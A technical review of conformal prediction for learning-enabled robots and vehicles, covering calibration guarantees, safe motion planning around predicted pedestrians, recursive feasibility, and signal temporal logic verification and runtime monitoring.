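# Conformal prediction for safe planning and verification of learning-enabled systems

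## What conformal prediction guarantees about a learned component

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding a predictor's errors. The user picks a failure probability δ, such as 5%, and supplies examples with both the prediction and the true outcome. The method returns a bound, and the error in the next case exceeds it with probability at most δ. This holds for any predictor, including an opaque neural network, and any data distribution, provided that the next case comes from the same source as the examples. Vladimir Vovk and others introduced the method in 1999. Since 2022, control engineers have applied it to learning-enabled systems, meaning robots, cars, aircraft and other systems in which at least one part (perception, prediction or control) is learned from data.

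Much of that work involves Lars Lindemann, who was at the University of Pennsylvania, where George Pappas works, and the University of Southern California, where Jyotirmoy Deshmukh works, before moving to ETH Zurich. Lindemann, Pappas and Deshmukh wrote a survey of the field with Yiqi Zhao and Xinyi Yu, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. In the seminar talk *Safe Control for Learning-Enabled Autonomy with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann (2024) recommended the method for its simplicity, generality and efficiency, and made the partly fair criticism that existing optimization techniques are either conservative or not scalable.

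### What exhaustive verification costs

An exhaustive verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the output. It either proves that the output meets the requirement for every input in the set or finds an input for which it does not. A typical requirement is that the network gives an image the same label when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 1/255.

The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. The most common kind, the ReLU, passes a positive input through and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as every unit's input keeps the same sign, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But n units whose inputs could take either sign leave up to 2ⁿ regions to consider. Good tools avoid visiting most of them by using outer bounds on the output that are quick to compute and splitting the problem only where those bounds are too loose. No known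 method is fast in the worst case. A question about a ReLU network with one hidden layer can easily encode 3-SAT, the textbook hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and the field's annual competition uses such networks as tests.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool in the same competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, which included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. So size alone no longer prevents verification, at least when the input set is a small neighbourhood of one image. Running time is still erratic. Verifying one property of ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs each, originally took between seconds and days, and some runs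 never finished. α,β-CROWN ran out of time (1,000 seconds) on 658 of 10,000 properties for one image classifier and on 1,433 for a wider version of the same network. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers cut them down to make verification feasible. Verifiers also have bugs. The organizers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from one highly ranked tool, though only one from the winner.

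Even with faster tools, a proof of this kind would cover only what the network computes. Suppose the requirement is that a predicted position lies within a metre of where a pedestrian will actually be. The pedestrian is not part of the network, and no formula gives the true position, so the requirement cannot be proved without a trusted model of how pedestrians move.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a set of tutorial slides by Lindemann and Deshmukh, divides older methods into exact solvers, which scale badly, and relaxations, whose bounds are so conservative that safe systems fail the check. Conformal prediction treats the predictor as a black box and uses only its errors on a sample, so nearly all the computation is running the network on that sample and sorting the results. The guarantee covers a share of at least 1 − δ of cases like those in the sample, not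 every case, and it doesn't identify the remaining cases or limit how bad they are. Some verification tools now offer both kinds of guarantee. Ladner and colleagues write that Vanderbilt University's NNV has a conformal mode that handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### The split procedure

The usual version is split conformal prediction, so named because it divides the data between training and calibration. It has four steps:

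1. Train the predictor on one part of the data.
2. Take K further examples, the calibration set, and compute a nonconformity score for each. The score is a number that measures how badly the prediction turned out, for instance the distance in metres between a pedestrian's predicted and actual position.
3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Let p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the p-th smallest score as the bound C. If p is larger than K, set C to infinity.

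For a new case, the prediction region is the set of all outcomes whose score is at most C. If the score is distance, the region is a disc of radius C around the predicted position.

The proof assumes that the scores are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution does not change when their order does. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Let R₀ be the score of the new case and R₁, …, R_K the calibration scores, and assume for now that there are no ties. When all K+1 scores are sorted by size, R₀ is equally likely to occupy any place, so it is among the p smallest with probability p/(K+1). If it is, at most p−1 calibration scores lie below it, so the p-th smallest calibration score, C, is at least as large as R₀ and the bound holds. Otherwise, at least p calibration scores lie below R₀ and the bound fails. The bound therefore holds with probability exactly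 p/(K+1), which the rounding in step 4 makes at least 1 − δ. Ties can only increase this probability, because the bound also holds when R₀ = C.

With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, (K+1)(1−δ) = 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to p = 96. If the 96th smallest error in the calibration set is 0.8 metres, a disc of radius 0.8 metres around the next prediction contains the pedestrian with probability 96/101, or about 95.05%.

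The method is so general because the argument doesn't depend on any property of the network or the distribution. For the same reason, the guarantee is not evidence that the predictor is good. A very poor predictor also reaches 95% coverage, but its disc might be as wide as a street.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which is easily violated. A hundred consecutive video frames from one drive are strongly correlated, so they can't be treated as a hundred independent examples. An engineer who adjusts the network after looking at the calibration errors has used the calibration set as training data. Pedestrians may also walk differently around a car that brakes differently from the one that collected the data. Robust variants of the method tolerate a limited distribution shift of this sort, but they require a larger C.

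### How much data a small failure probability needs

The bound is finite only if p is at most K, or equivalently K ≥ (1−δ)/δ. For δ = 0.05, this requires at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19, C is the largest score. The minimum rises to 99 for δ = 0.01 and to 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million.

The number of calibration examples limits how small a failure probability conformal prediction can guarantee, which is a serious restriction when the concern is rare catastrophes. With 100 examples, the smallest it can support is 1/101, just under 1%. Below that, the method returns an infinite bound, which is valid but uninformative. Guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million takes about a million examples. That many may be easy to collect if each example is one predicted footstep, but a million whole drives or flights would take a research programme, and every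 run has to come from the conditions of deployment. Simulated runs are easier to collect, but the simulator may not match real conditions.

The bound also does not limit how severe the allowed failures are. In the example above, about one pedestrian in twenty will be outside the disc, and the distance could be a centimetre or ten metres. Extrapolating from ordinary errors to extreme ones requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution, and the appeal of conformal prediction is that it avoids such assumptions.

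### One calibration set or the average over many

The probability in the proof is taken over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. If a thousand laboratories each collected their own 100 examples, computed a bound and tested it on one new case, the bound would hold in about 950 of them.

A car manufacturer, however, has only one calibration set and puts the resulting bound into every vehicle. The share of future cases that this bound covers is fixed but not known exactly, and it can be above or below 95%.

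According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage given by a randomly drawn calibration set exactly follows a Beta distribution if the scores have no ties, and the same distribution is a lower bound otherwise. Conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores, so we can treat them as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The bound is the p-th smallest of K calibration scores, and the p-th smallest of K such numbers has a Beta distribution with parameters p and K+1−p. For K = 100 and δ = 0.05 this is Beta(96, 5), with mean 0.9505 and standard deviation 0.021, and about one calibration set in 42 yields a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new cases. For K = 1000 it is Beta(951, 50), and the standard deviation falls to 0.007. Even then, 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, though only slightly, which the marginal coverage guarantee allows.

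The manufacturer would do better with calibration-conditional coverage, which means that with high probability, at least 1 − β, over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting bound covers at least 1 − δ of new cases. Here β is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set whose bound covers too few cases, and it must be chosen along with δ. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that the split procedure provides this guarantee if a higher score is used as the bound, and gave more than one rule for how much higher.

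The simplest rule uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. The rule replaces δ in step 4 with δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). At K = 1000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01 (99% confidence), the square root is about 0.048, so δ is replaced by about 0.002. The bound moves from the 951st score to the 999th, which means the second-largest of the 1000 errors now sets the size of every prediction region. If the errors have a long tail, the region may be several times larger than before.

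Most of that increase arises because the inequality is loose, and an exact calculation avoids it. The m-th smallest score covers less than 95% of new cases only if at most K − m of the calibration scores fall in the worst 5% of the distribution. The number that fall there is binomial, with 1000 trials, probability 0.05 and mean 50. The chance of 34 or fewer is just under 1%, and the chance of 35 or fewer is about 1.4%. To keep the chance below 1%, K − m can be at most 34, so the 966th smallest score suffices.

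| Guarantee for δ = 0.05 | Score taken at K = 1000 | Fewest examples for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 951st | 19 |
| Calibration-conditional, 99% confidence, exact binomial | 966th | 90 |
| Calibration-conditional, 99% confidence, Hoeffding | 999th | 961 |

The Hoeffding version's only advantage seems to be its shorter formula, since a computer can evaluate the exact binomial version instantly. Even the binomial version needs about 4.6 million examples for 99% confidence at a failure probability of one in a million.

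Vovk points out that conformal prediction is close to an ordinary hold-out test. In a hold-out test, the engineer fixes a tolerance in advance and counts how many held-out examples exceed it, whereas in conformal prediction the engineer fixes that count and calculates the tolerance from the examples.

### Coverage for a particular input

Both guarantees concern shares of a population of cases, not the particular pedestrian now in front of the car, and the failures may be concentrated in one part of that population. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with an overall error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, so the 5% figure is wrong for both groups. A pedestrian predictor might likewise have different error rates in daylight and darkness.

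Without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee coverage of 1 − δ for each individual input. Vovk, building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, proved that a method with this guarantee for all distributions must return a region of infinite size, with probability at least 1 − δ, for almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Suppose a method returned finite regions on some patch of inputs. We could shrink the patch until the data set almost certainly contained no example from it, then change the distribution of outcomes only inside the patch, so that they scatter over an enormous range. The data would look the same, so the method would return the same finite regions, which would now nearly always miss the true outcome. To guarantee coverage under both distributions, the method must return infinite regions in the patch under both.

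Coverage can hold separately for each of a few categories, such as day and night, if the engineer defines them in advance and calibrates within each. Each category then needs at least 19 examples of its own, so the data run out quickly as the categories get finer. Another option, conformalized quantile regression, makes the region wider for inputs where errors tend to be larger. This often helps in practice, though the proven coverage is still an average over inputs.

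### The place of a conformal bound in guaranteed safe AI

A conformal bound applies to one component, but a safety case for a whole system needs more. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and coauthors set out in 2024, is one account of what such a case needs. These approaches aim for high-assurance quantitative guarantees and have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

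Conformal prediction can contribute a good deal to the world model. A neural network that forecasts pedestrians' positions is a world model of doubtful accuracy. A conformal bound turns its single prediction into a region that contains the true position with a known probability, and a planner can then avoid that region. The same step extends from single positions to whole trajectories. Conformal prediction contributes nothing to the specification, so people still have to decide and write down that a car must keep two metres from pedestrians.

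Conformal prediction can also provide part of the verification. The calibration scores and the rank argument form a certificate that an outsider can recheck in minutes. But the certificate guarantees only how often its bound holds, and it depends on exchangeability. The sorted scores cannot establish exchangeability, so an auditor would have to look at how the engineers collected the data.

In *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*, a talk in the monthly Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, Lindemann presented conformal prediction as an alternative to "inefficient and conservative model-based verification techniques" and used it to compute, while a system is running, the probability that it will violate its specification. Others in the series still favour formal proof. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, announced a talk in which Gagandeep Singh of the University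 of Illinois would argue that formal verification's reputation for not scaling has pushed developers of frontier AI towards less rigorous substitutes. The 2026 competition results give that view some support, although the largest network in them is tiny compared with a frontier language model.

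## Planning a route around agents whose motion is predicted

A robot crossing a crowd has to stay clear of every pedestrian throughout its mission, so it needs many prediction regions that all hold at the same time, and a planner that keeps out of them. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023, first posted in 2022) supplied both. Its planner uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, then plans again from the new state.

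### The task and its assumptions

Let xₜ be the robot's state at time t, and Yₜ the positions of the agents around it. The robot is safe when c(xₜ, Yₜ) ≥ 0, where c is typically the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus a required clearance. The task is to choose controls that keep the robot safe at every step of a T-step mission with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability applies to the whole mission, so with δ = 0.05 at most one mission in twenty may include a violation. The method works with any predictor that turns past positions into predicted future ones.

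The guarantee assumes that the engineer has a data set of independent agent trajectories from the same distribution as the ones the robot will meet, and that the robot's own movements do not change that distribution. Pedestrians who stop for an approaching car violate the second assumption. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this assumption holds approximately when the car drives cautiously enough not to disturb anyone. The theory also assumes that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, which mattered in one of their experiments.

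### How the planner works

The first three steps take place before the mission, and the others repeat during it.

1. Run the predictor on each of the K calibration trajectories. For each time t, and each later time up to H steps ahead, record the distance between the predicted and actual positions. With several agents, record the largest of their errors.
2. Divide the failure probability δ by the number of steps in the mission, T.
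3. For each pair of times, find the radius C of the prediction region from the K errors as for a single prediction, but with δ/T in place of δ.
4. Observe the agents and predict their next H positions.
5. Find the cheapest sequence of controls for which c(x, Ŷ) ≥ L·C at each of those H steps, where Ŷ is the predicted position.
6. Apply the first control and go back to step 4.

L is the Lipschitz constant of c, which means that if the agents' positions shift by a distance d, c changes by at most L·d. When c is a distance, L is 1, and step 5 amounts to staying an extra C metres away from each predicted position.

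With K = 2000, T = 20 and δ = 0.05, each step gets a failure probability of δ/T = 0.0025. Since (K+1)(1−δ/T) = 2001 × 0.9975 = 1995.9975, the radius is the 1996th smallest error, and only four of the 2000 errors lie above it. A single prediction at δ = 0.05 would need only the 1901st. Splitting δ across the steps also raises the minimum number of trajectories needed for a finite radius from 19 to 399.

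Lindemann and colleagues describe the optimisation in step 5 as convex, and so easy to solve reliably, under conditions that include a convex c. This seems to be a slip, because the constraint c ≥ 0 describes a convex set when c is concave. The space outside a disc is not convex either, so in practice a solver may return a mediocre plan or fail to find one that exists. The safety guarantee still holds if the plan is mediocre, as long as it meets the constraints. Failing to find a plan is more serious, because the guarantee assumes that the solver finds one every time.

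### Why one-step-ahead regions are enough

Suppose that at time t the solver has found a plan. Its next state satisfies c(xₜ₊₁, Ŷₜ₊₁) ≥ L·Cₜ₊₁, where Ŷₜ₊₁ is the prediction made at time t and Cₜ₊₁ is its radius. The robot carries out this step, so xₜ₊₁ is the state it actually reaches. If the true position Yₜ₊₁ lies within the radius, then

c(xₜ₊₁, Yₜ₊₁) ≥ c(xₜ₊₁, Ŷₜ₊₁) − L‖Yₜ₊₁ − Ŷₜ₊₁‖ ≥ L·Cₜ₊₁ − L·Cₜ₊₁ = 0,

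and the robot is safe at time t+1.

Each of the T regions fails with probability at most δ/T. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality), so the probability that at least one region fails during the mission is at most T × δ/T = δ. This bound assumes that pedestrians ignore the robot, since otherwise the failure rates measured on the calibration data would not carry over to the mission.

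The proof doesn't use the regions for two or more steps ahead, because the robot always replans before relying on them. Their purpose is to make the robot turn early enough to avoid getting trapped. Lindemann and Deshmukh point out in their survey that the planner can therefore shrink these regions without affecting the guarantee. For a distant step, it can use the smaller radius that will apply once that step is only one step away.

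A similar proof covers an open-loop controller, which plans the whole mission at the start and never revises the plan. This controller must use regions predicted at time zero, which grow quickly with the horizon.

### Tests with simulated pedestrians

The first experiment used ORCA, a simulator of pedestrians who steer around one another. A robot had to get past three of them to a goal in 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Lindemann and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on 2000 trajectories, calibrated on another 2000 and tested on 500. In 498 of the 500 tests (99.6%, against a target of 95%), the pedestrians stayed within the regions predicted at time zero for all 20 steps. The planning objective, a sum of squared speeds that penalised long routes, averaged 414 for the open-loop controller and 367.1 for the one that replanned, which is 11% lower.

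The second experiment put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds with two planning steps per second, and the car looked five seconds ahead. The car violated the safety constraint in one of 100 test runs. The theorem allows a failure probability of 5%, so Lindemann and colleagues take this result as confirming the theorem. But the planner in CARLA departed from the theorem in three ways.

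A 30-second mission at two steps per second has 60 steps, but the CARLA experiment divided δ by 30 because collecting data in CARLA is slow and only 1500 calibration trajectories were available. The radius at each step was then the second-largest calibration error, which a new trajectory exceeds with probability at most 2/1501. Over 60 steps, the failure probability could therefore reach 8% rather than 5%. Dividing by 60 was possible, since it requires only 1199 trajectories, but the radius at each step would then have been the largest error, making it depend on a single unlucky trajectory.

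They also used a single radius for each prediction horizon throughout the mission. Calibration gives a separate radius for, say, a two-step-ahead prediction at each time, but these were similar, so they used the smallest. The largest would have been the safe choice, since the smallest is too small at every other time. Using the smallest did little visible harm here, as the one-step-ahead regions held 99.985% of the time, compared with the 99.83% that the theory required.

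The most serious departure is the use of slack variables, which let the solver violate the safety constraint in exchange for a penalty in the objective. Lindemann and colleagues added them because the simulated car did not move exactly like the planner's simple bicycle model. The theorem doesn't cover steps where the solver uses the slack, and they don't report how often that happened.

So the theorem does not apply to the CARLA runs as performed, and the result can only be treated as an ordinary hold-out test. If the true violation rate were 4.7%, the chance of seeing at most one violation in 100 runs would be about 5%. The experiment therefore supports a rate below 5%, but only narrowly and only for this intersection. In both experiments the pedestrians followed trajectories collected beforehand, so they could not react to the robot.

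### One score for the whole trajectory

The ORCA regions covered 99.6% of trajectories, above the 95% target, because the failures were concentrated in the same few trajectories. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly at the third step is usually outside the predicted regions at the fourth and fifth steps as well, and the union bound counts each of these failures separately. If the 20 regions failed independently, each with probability 0.0025, the bound would be nearly tight, since at least one region would fail in 4.9% of missions, close to the 5% allowed.

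Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the split by giving each trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error:

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where Rₜ is the prediction error at step t and αₜ is a positive weight. Ordinary conformal prediction, at the full δ, then gives a bound C on R. If the largest weighted error is at most C, every weighted error is, so the error at each step t is at most C/αₜ. All T regions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, without a union bound.

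Any positive weights give a valid guarantee, but poorly chosen ones give useless regions. Prediction errors usually grow with time, so with equal weights the last step would nearly always determine the score, and the first step's region would be as wide as the last step's. Like the predictor, the weights have to be chosen using data separate from the calibration data, so that the calibration scores stay exchangeable with the new score.

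A simple choice is to set αₜ to one divided by the largest error at step t in the separate data. Cleaveland and colleagues instead look for the weights, summing to one, that minimise the 1 − δ quantile of R. Stated directly, this problem needs a yes-or-no variable for every trajectory and step to mark which weighted error is the largest. They prove that the optimal value stays the same if those variables are dropped and R is only required to be at least as large as each weighted error, because the minimisation already pushes the quantile down. The result is a linear complementarity program, which is a linear program plus conditions that one of two quantities must be zero. In their pedestrian experiment, this program took 0.207 seconds to solve, compared with 0.525 seconds for the original.

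Lindemann and Deshmukh compared the methods on pedestrians simulated with ORCA over 20 steps, with a target coverage of 0.95. They used 596 trajectories for calibration and 50 to set the weights, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

| Method | Score that sets the radius | Average coverage | Time to compute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ split over steps | 596th of 596, at each step | 0.994 | none needed |
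| Single score, simple weights | 568th of 596 | 0.946 | 0.00016 s |
| Single score, optimised weights | 568th of 596 | 0.946 | 0.08291 s |

With this much data, the split method has to use the largest error seen at each step. The single-score methods can discard the 28 worst trajectories. They gave smaller regions, and the optimised weights gave the smallest, but their coverage is slightly low. In theory, the average should be at least 568/597, or 0.951, and the average over 500 repetitions should be closer to that than 0.946. One possible cause is that the repetitions reused some of the same trajectories, so their errors did not average out.

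The difference in computing time hardly matters at this scale, because the engineer computes the weights once, before deployment. It could matter for long missions, since Lindemann and Deshmukh warn that the optimisation may slow drastically with more steps or more data. The simple weights look like a sensible default.

The gain from using a single score depends on how the prediction errors are distributed. Cleaveland and colleagues also predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet during manoeuvres to avoid the ground. The split method covered 99.3% of trajectories and theirs covered 95.3%, much as with pedestrians, but the regions shrank by less. They attribute this to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, which makes the regions shrink more when an extreme quantile is replaced by the 95% quantile. They also varied how many of the jet's 1000 calibration trajectories they used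 to set the weights. Using 400 instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller but left fewer trajectories for the conformal step, and the standard deviation of the coverage rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points.

### When the planner finds no safe route

Smaller prediction regions make it more likely that a safe plan exists, but the regions around a dense crowd can still cover every way through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The safety guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes a feasible plan at every step. Stopping isn't always safe, since a pedestrian can walk into a stationary robot.

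Control engineers want recursive feasibility, meaning that if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. They usually require each plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. This works when the constraints are known in advance, but here they depend on predictions the robot hasn't made yet, and a new prediction may place a pedestrian in the planned path. Lindemann and Deshmukh call the general case an open problem.

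Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, solve this problem for missions of fixed length in which every plan extends to the end of the mission. They use a single score, the largest normalised error over all pairs of prediction time and target time. A 20-step mission has 210 such pairs. With probability 1 − δ, every region predicted during the mission then contains the pedestrian's actual position at the target time. For example, the pedestrian's position at step 10 lies inside the regions predicted for that step at step 0, step 1, and so on. The robot therefore needs to avoid only one of these regions to be safe at step 10, and the planner may choose the least restrictive. Each new prediction adds a region to choose from and leaves the earlier ones valid, so the rest of the old plan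 always remains feasible.

However, the whole mission must be planned at the start, when the regions for late steps are widest. Lindemann and colleagues found this infeasible in CARLA. Their regions were wider because they split δ, so a single score might have helped, but a 30-second forecast of a pedestrian is bound to be imprecise.

Recursive feasibility is easier to prove when the uncertainty lies in the robot and not in other agents. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves that, for a linear system with random disturbances, a planning problem that is feasible at the start remains feasible at every later step, and the constraints hold jointly over time with the chosen probability. The proof drops the first step of the previous plan and adds a safe step at the end, which gives a plan that no new prediction of a pedestrian's motion can invalidate.

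Most planners for moving obstacles still assume that a feasible plan exists or work around the lack of one. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) saves computation by using accurate but computationally demanding predictors only for the riskiest obstacles. Its safety result assumes a feasible plan and excludes obstacles that the planner has judged to pose negligible risk. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies the 2022 idea to a robot that balances on a ball and has to lean to accelerate. The limit on its lean also limits how sharply it can swerve, so an obstacle can come into view too fast for it to avoid. The planner therefore softens its constraints when it uses predictions, and keeps a fallback plan.

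A planner can also keep plans feasible by requiring less confidence about the distant future. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a planner that randomly grows a tree of possible routes. The required confidence falls linearly from the first step to the last, and the robot carries out only the first segment before planning again. This fits the proof above, in which only the next step matters for safety. In one simulated run, a version without conformal regions collided, while the version with them kept its confidence high. However, the regions adapt during the run, and the guarantee for that kind of adaptation concerns the long-run share of errors, not a particular mission.

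Liang and colleagues also built a planner for graphs, such as grids or road networks, that plans the whole route in advance. It lists the time intervals in which each location is safe at several confidence levels, then searches for a fast route through them. Here the guarantee must account for every step, and the failure probabilities add up as before. At 95% confidence per step, the bound on the total failure probability reaches 100% after 20 steps, so routes of that length or longer have no guarantee. A 50-step route would need 99.9% confidence at each step to keep the bound at 5%.

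### When the robot does not follow its own model

Conformal prediction can also bound the mismatch that led to the slack variables in CARLA. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) plan with an approximate model of a robot whose true dynamics are unknown. They draw a set of planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, they plan a route with the model and run the same controls on the real system. The problem's score is the largest distance between the planned and actual trajectories. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by the conformal bound on this score. Whenever the bound holds, any plan that succeeds in the tightened problem also succeeds on the real robot.

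They calibrated on 100 problems and tested on 100 more, each with five fixed obstacles. One system was a simulated quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. As the target probability rose from 30% to 90%, the share of its plans that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80% to 100%. Planning without the margin on the same problems succeeded about 55% of the time. The planner found a plan less often as the target rose, but it still found one for most problems.

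The theorem does not fully cover these results, for two reasons. First, the score should be the worst deviation over every control sequence that solves the problem in the model. That is impossible to compute, so Natraj and colleagues used ten sequences per problem. Second, they expect the success rate among returned plans to be at least the target, but the guarantee is an average over all problems, including those for which the planner finds no plan. The failures could all fall among the problems for which it does find one. If the target is 90% and the planner returns a plan for 80% of problems, up to 12.5% (0.10/0.80) of those plans could fail without violating the guarantee.

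## Checking temporal requirements before and during operation

The planners above keep a robot safe at every step. Many requirements also involve order and deadlines, such as returning to a lane within a few seconds of drifting out. Engineers write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for specifying how signals should behave over time. Conformal prediction can check an STL requirement on a finished design, even one whose controller has no guarantee, or on a single run in progress.

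### Requirements with a margin

Two requirements from the experiments below show how STL works. An aircraft must stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps. If a car is 1.25 metres or more from the lane centre, it must, within 5 seconds, begin a 5-second stretch in which it stays within 1.25 metres of the centre.

STL builds requirements like these from simple conditions of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the system's state. Every requirement has a robustness ρ, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies it (positive) or violates it (negative). The calculation works outwards from the simple conditions:

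| Part of the requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x) |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A, during an interval | the smallest ρ(A) in the interval |
| eventually A, during an interval | the largest ρ(A) in the interval |

For the aircraft, ρ is the lowest altitude in metres over the 200 steps, minus 750. If the lowest altitude is 790 metres, ρ = 40, and if it is 735 metres, ρ = −15.

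The car's requirement has the form "if A then B", which is the same as "not A, or B". With d(t) for the distance from the lane centre at time t, and the requirement in force from the tenth second of driving,

ρ = min over t ≥ 10 of max{ 1.25 − d(t), max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 5 of min over 0 ≤ r ≤ 5 of [1.25 − d(t+s+r)] }.

Suppose the car is 1.5 metres out at t = 12 but no more than 1 metre out from t = 15 to t = 20. At t = 12 the first term is −0.25. The second is at least 0.25, because the stretch within 1 metre can start at s = 3, so the drift doesn't violate the requirement. This requirement doesn't limit how far the car may stray during those few seconds, so the experiments include another, that d never exceeds 2.25 metres.

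### Checking a finished design

To check a design before deployment, Lindemann and Deshmukh give each complete run the score −ρ, where ρ is the run's robustness, so that worse runs have higher scores. The usual conformal step then gives a bound C such that a new run has robustness of at least −C with probability at least 1 − δ. The design passes if C is below zero.

With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 191st smallest score, because 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, which rounds up to 191. C is negative exactly when at least 191 runs have positive robustness, so the design passes if at most nine runs fail.

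Because the guarantee is only marginal, a pass doesn't establish that the true failure rate is below 5%. A design that fails in 6% of runs has a 23% chance of producing nine or fewer failures in 200. By the exact binomial calculation, an engineer who wants 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% can accept no more than three failures in 200.

Counting failures is enough for a pass/fail verdict, and statistical model checking, an older family of methods, does much the same. Robustness also measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. Lindemann and Deshmukh checked a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole's angle had to stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of its starting area for 228 steps. With 100 calibration runs, the bound C averaged −0.113 over 500 repetitions. With C at that value, the angle stays within about 0.087 of upright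 in at least 95% of runs, less than half the allowed deviation.

### Monitoring a run in progress

Even a design with a true failure rate below 5% will have some bad runs, and an operator would like to recognise them early. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all trajectories satisfy the requirement. Before a run starts, the best estimate of its chance of satisfying it is 50%. After 100 steps, a neural network can predict the rest of the trajectory well enough to give a more confident answer about that run.

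They propose two monitors. Both observe the run up to some time t and predict the remaining states with any trajectory predictor.

The direct monitor computes the robustness of the predicted trajectory, ρ̂, and calibrates the error in ρ̂. Each calibration run gets the score ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive when the predicted robustness was too high. The conformal bound on this score is C, and the monitor passes a new run if ρ̂ > C.

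The indirect monitor calibrates the predicted states by building a region around each one, splitting δ over the steps as the early planners did. For each simple condition, it takes the worst value of h in the region, or a lower bound from the planners' Lipschitz margin. The minima and maxima in the table combine these values into a worst-case robustness, and the monitor passes the run if the result is positive. This works because raising an input to a minimum or maximum never lowers the output. Negation would reverse this, so the engineer first rewrites the requirement without negations, which is always possible.

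The indirect monitor is more cautious, partly because it splits δ and partly because it uses the worst-case value of each condition separately, even when those worst cases can't occur together. For example, every number satisfies the requirement "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 0" with robustness of at least 0.5. But if the region for x runs from −1 to 2, the worst value of each condition is −1, so the monitor returns −1 and does not pass the run.

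| | Direct | Indirect, splitting δ |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest calibration runs for 200 future steps, δ = 0.05 | 19 | 3,999 |
| Work when the requirement changes | recompute the scores from stored runs | none, if the regions cover the new horizon |
| Information for the operator | one margin for the whole requirement | a margin for each condition at each step |

The last row shows the main reason to use the indirect monitor. If a run doesn't pass, the operator can see that the problem is, say, altitude at step 140 and not speed, and can replan. Neither monitor needs a new predictor when the requirement changes.

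Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi developed a different monitor at the same time, in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of STL requirements for stochastic processes* (2022). They train a network to estimate a quantile of the robustness directly, without predicting a trajectory, then correct the estimate by conformalized quantile regression. Lindemann and colleagues point out that the method assumes a Markovian system, one whose future depends only on its present state. It also needs a new network for each requirement, and like the direct monitor it doesn't show which condition is at risk. However, Lindemann and Deshmukh concede that trajectory predictors may be harder to train.

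### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both monitors on a simulated F-16, again during a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. At step 230, each monitor had to determine whether the jet would stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. A recurrent network trained on 1,520 runs predicted the altitude. They used another 5,680 runs for calibration and 100 for testing.

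The direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs, against a target of 95%. With either monitor, no test run that passed went on to violate the requirement. The indirect monitor gave visibly lower estimates of robustness, as expected from its calibration. It splits δ = 0.05 over 200 steps, which leaves 0.00025 per step. At that level, even with 5,680 runs, the radius at each step is the largest error in the calibration set. The direct monitor uses the 5,397th smallest score, so the worst 283 runs do not affect its bound.

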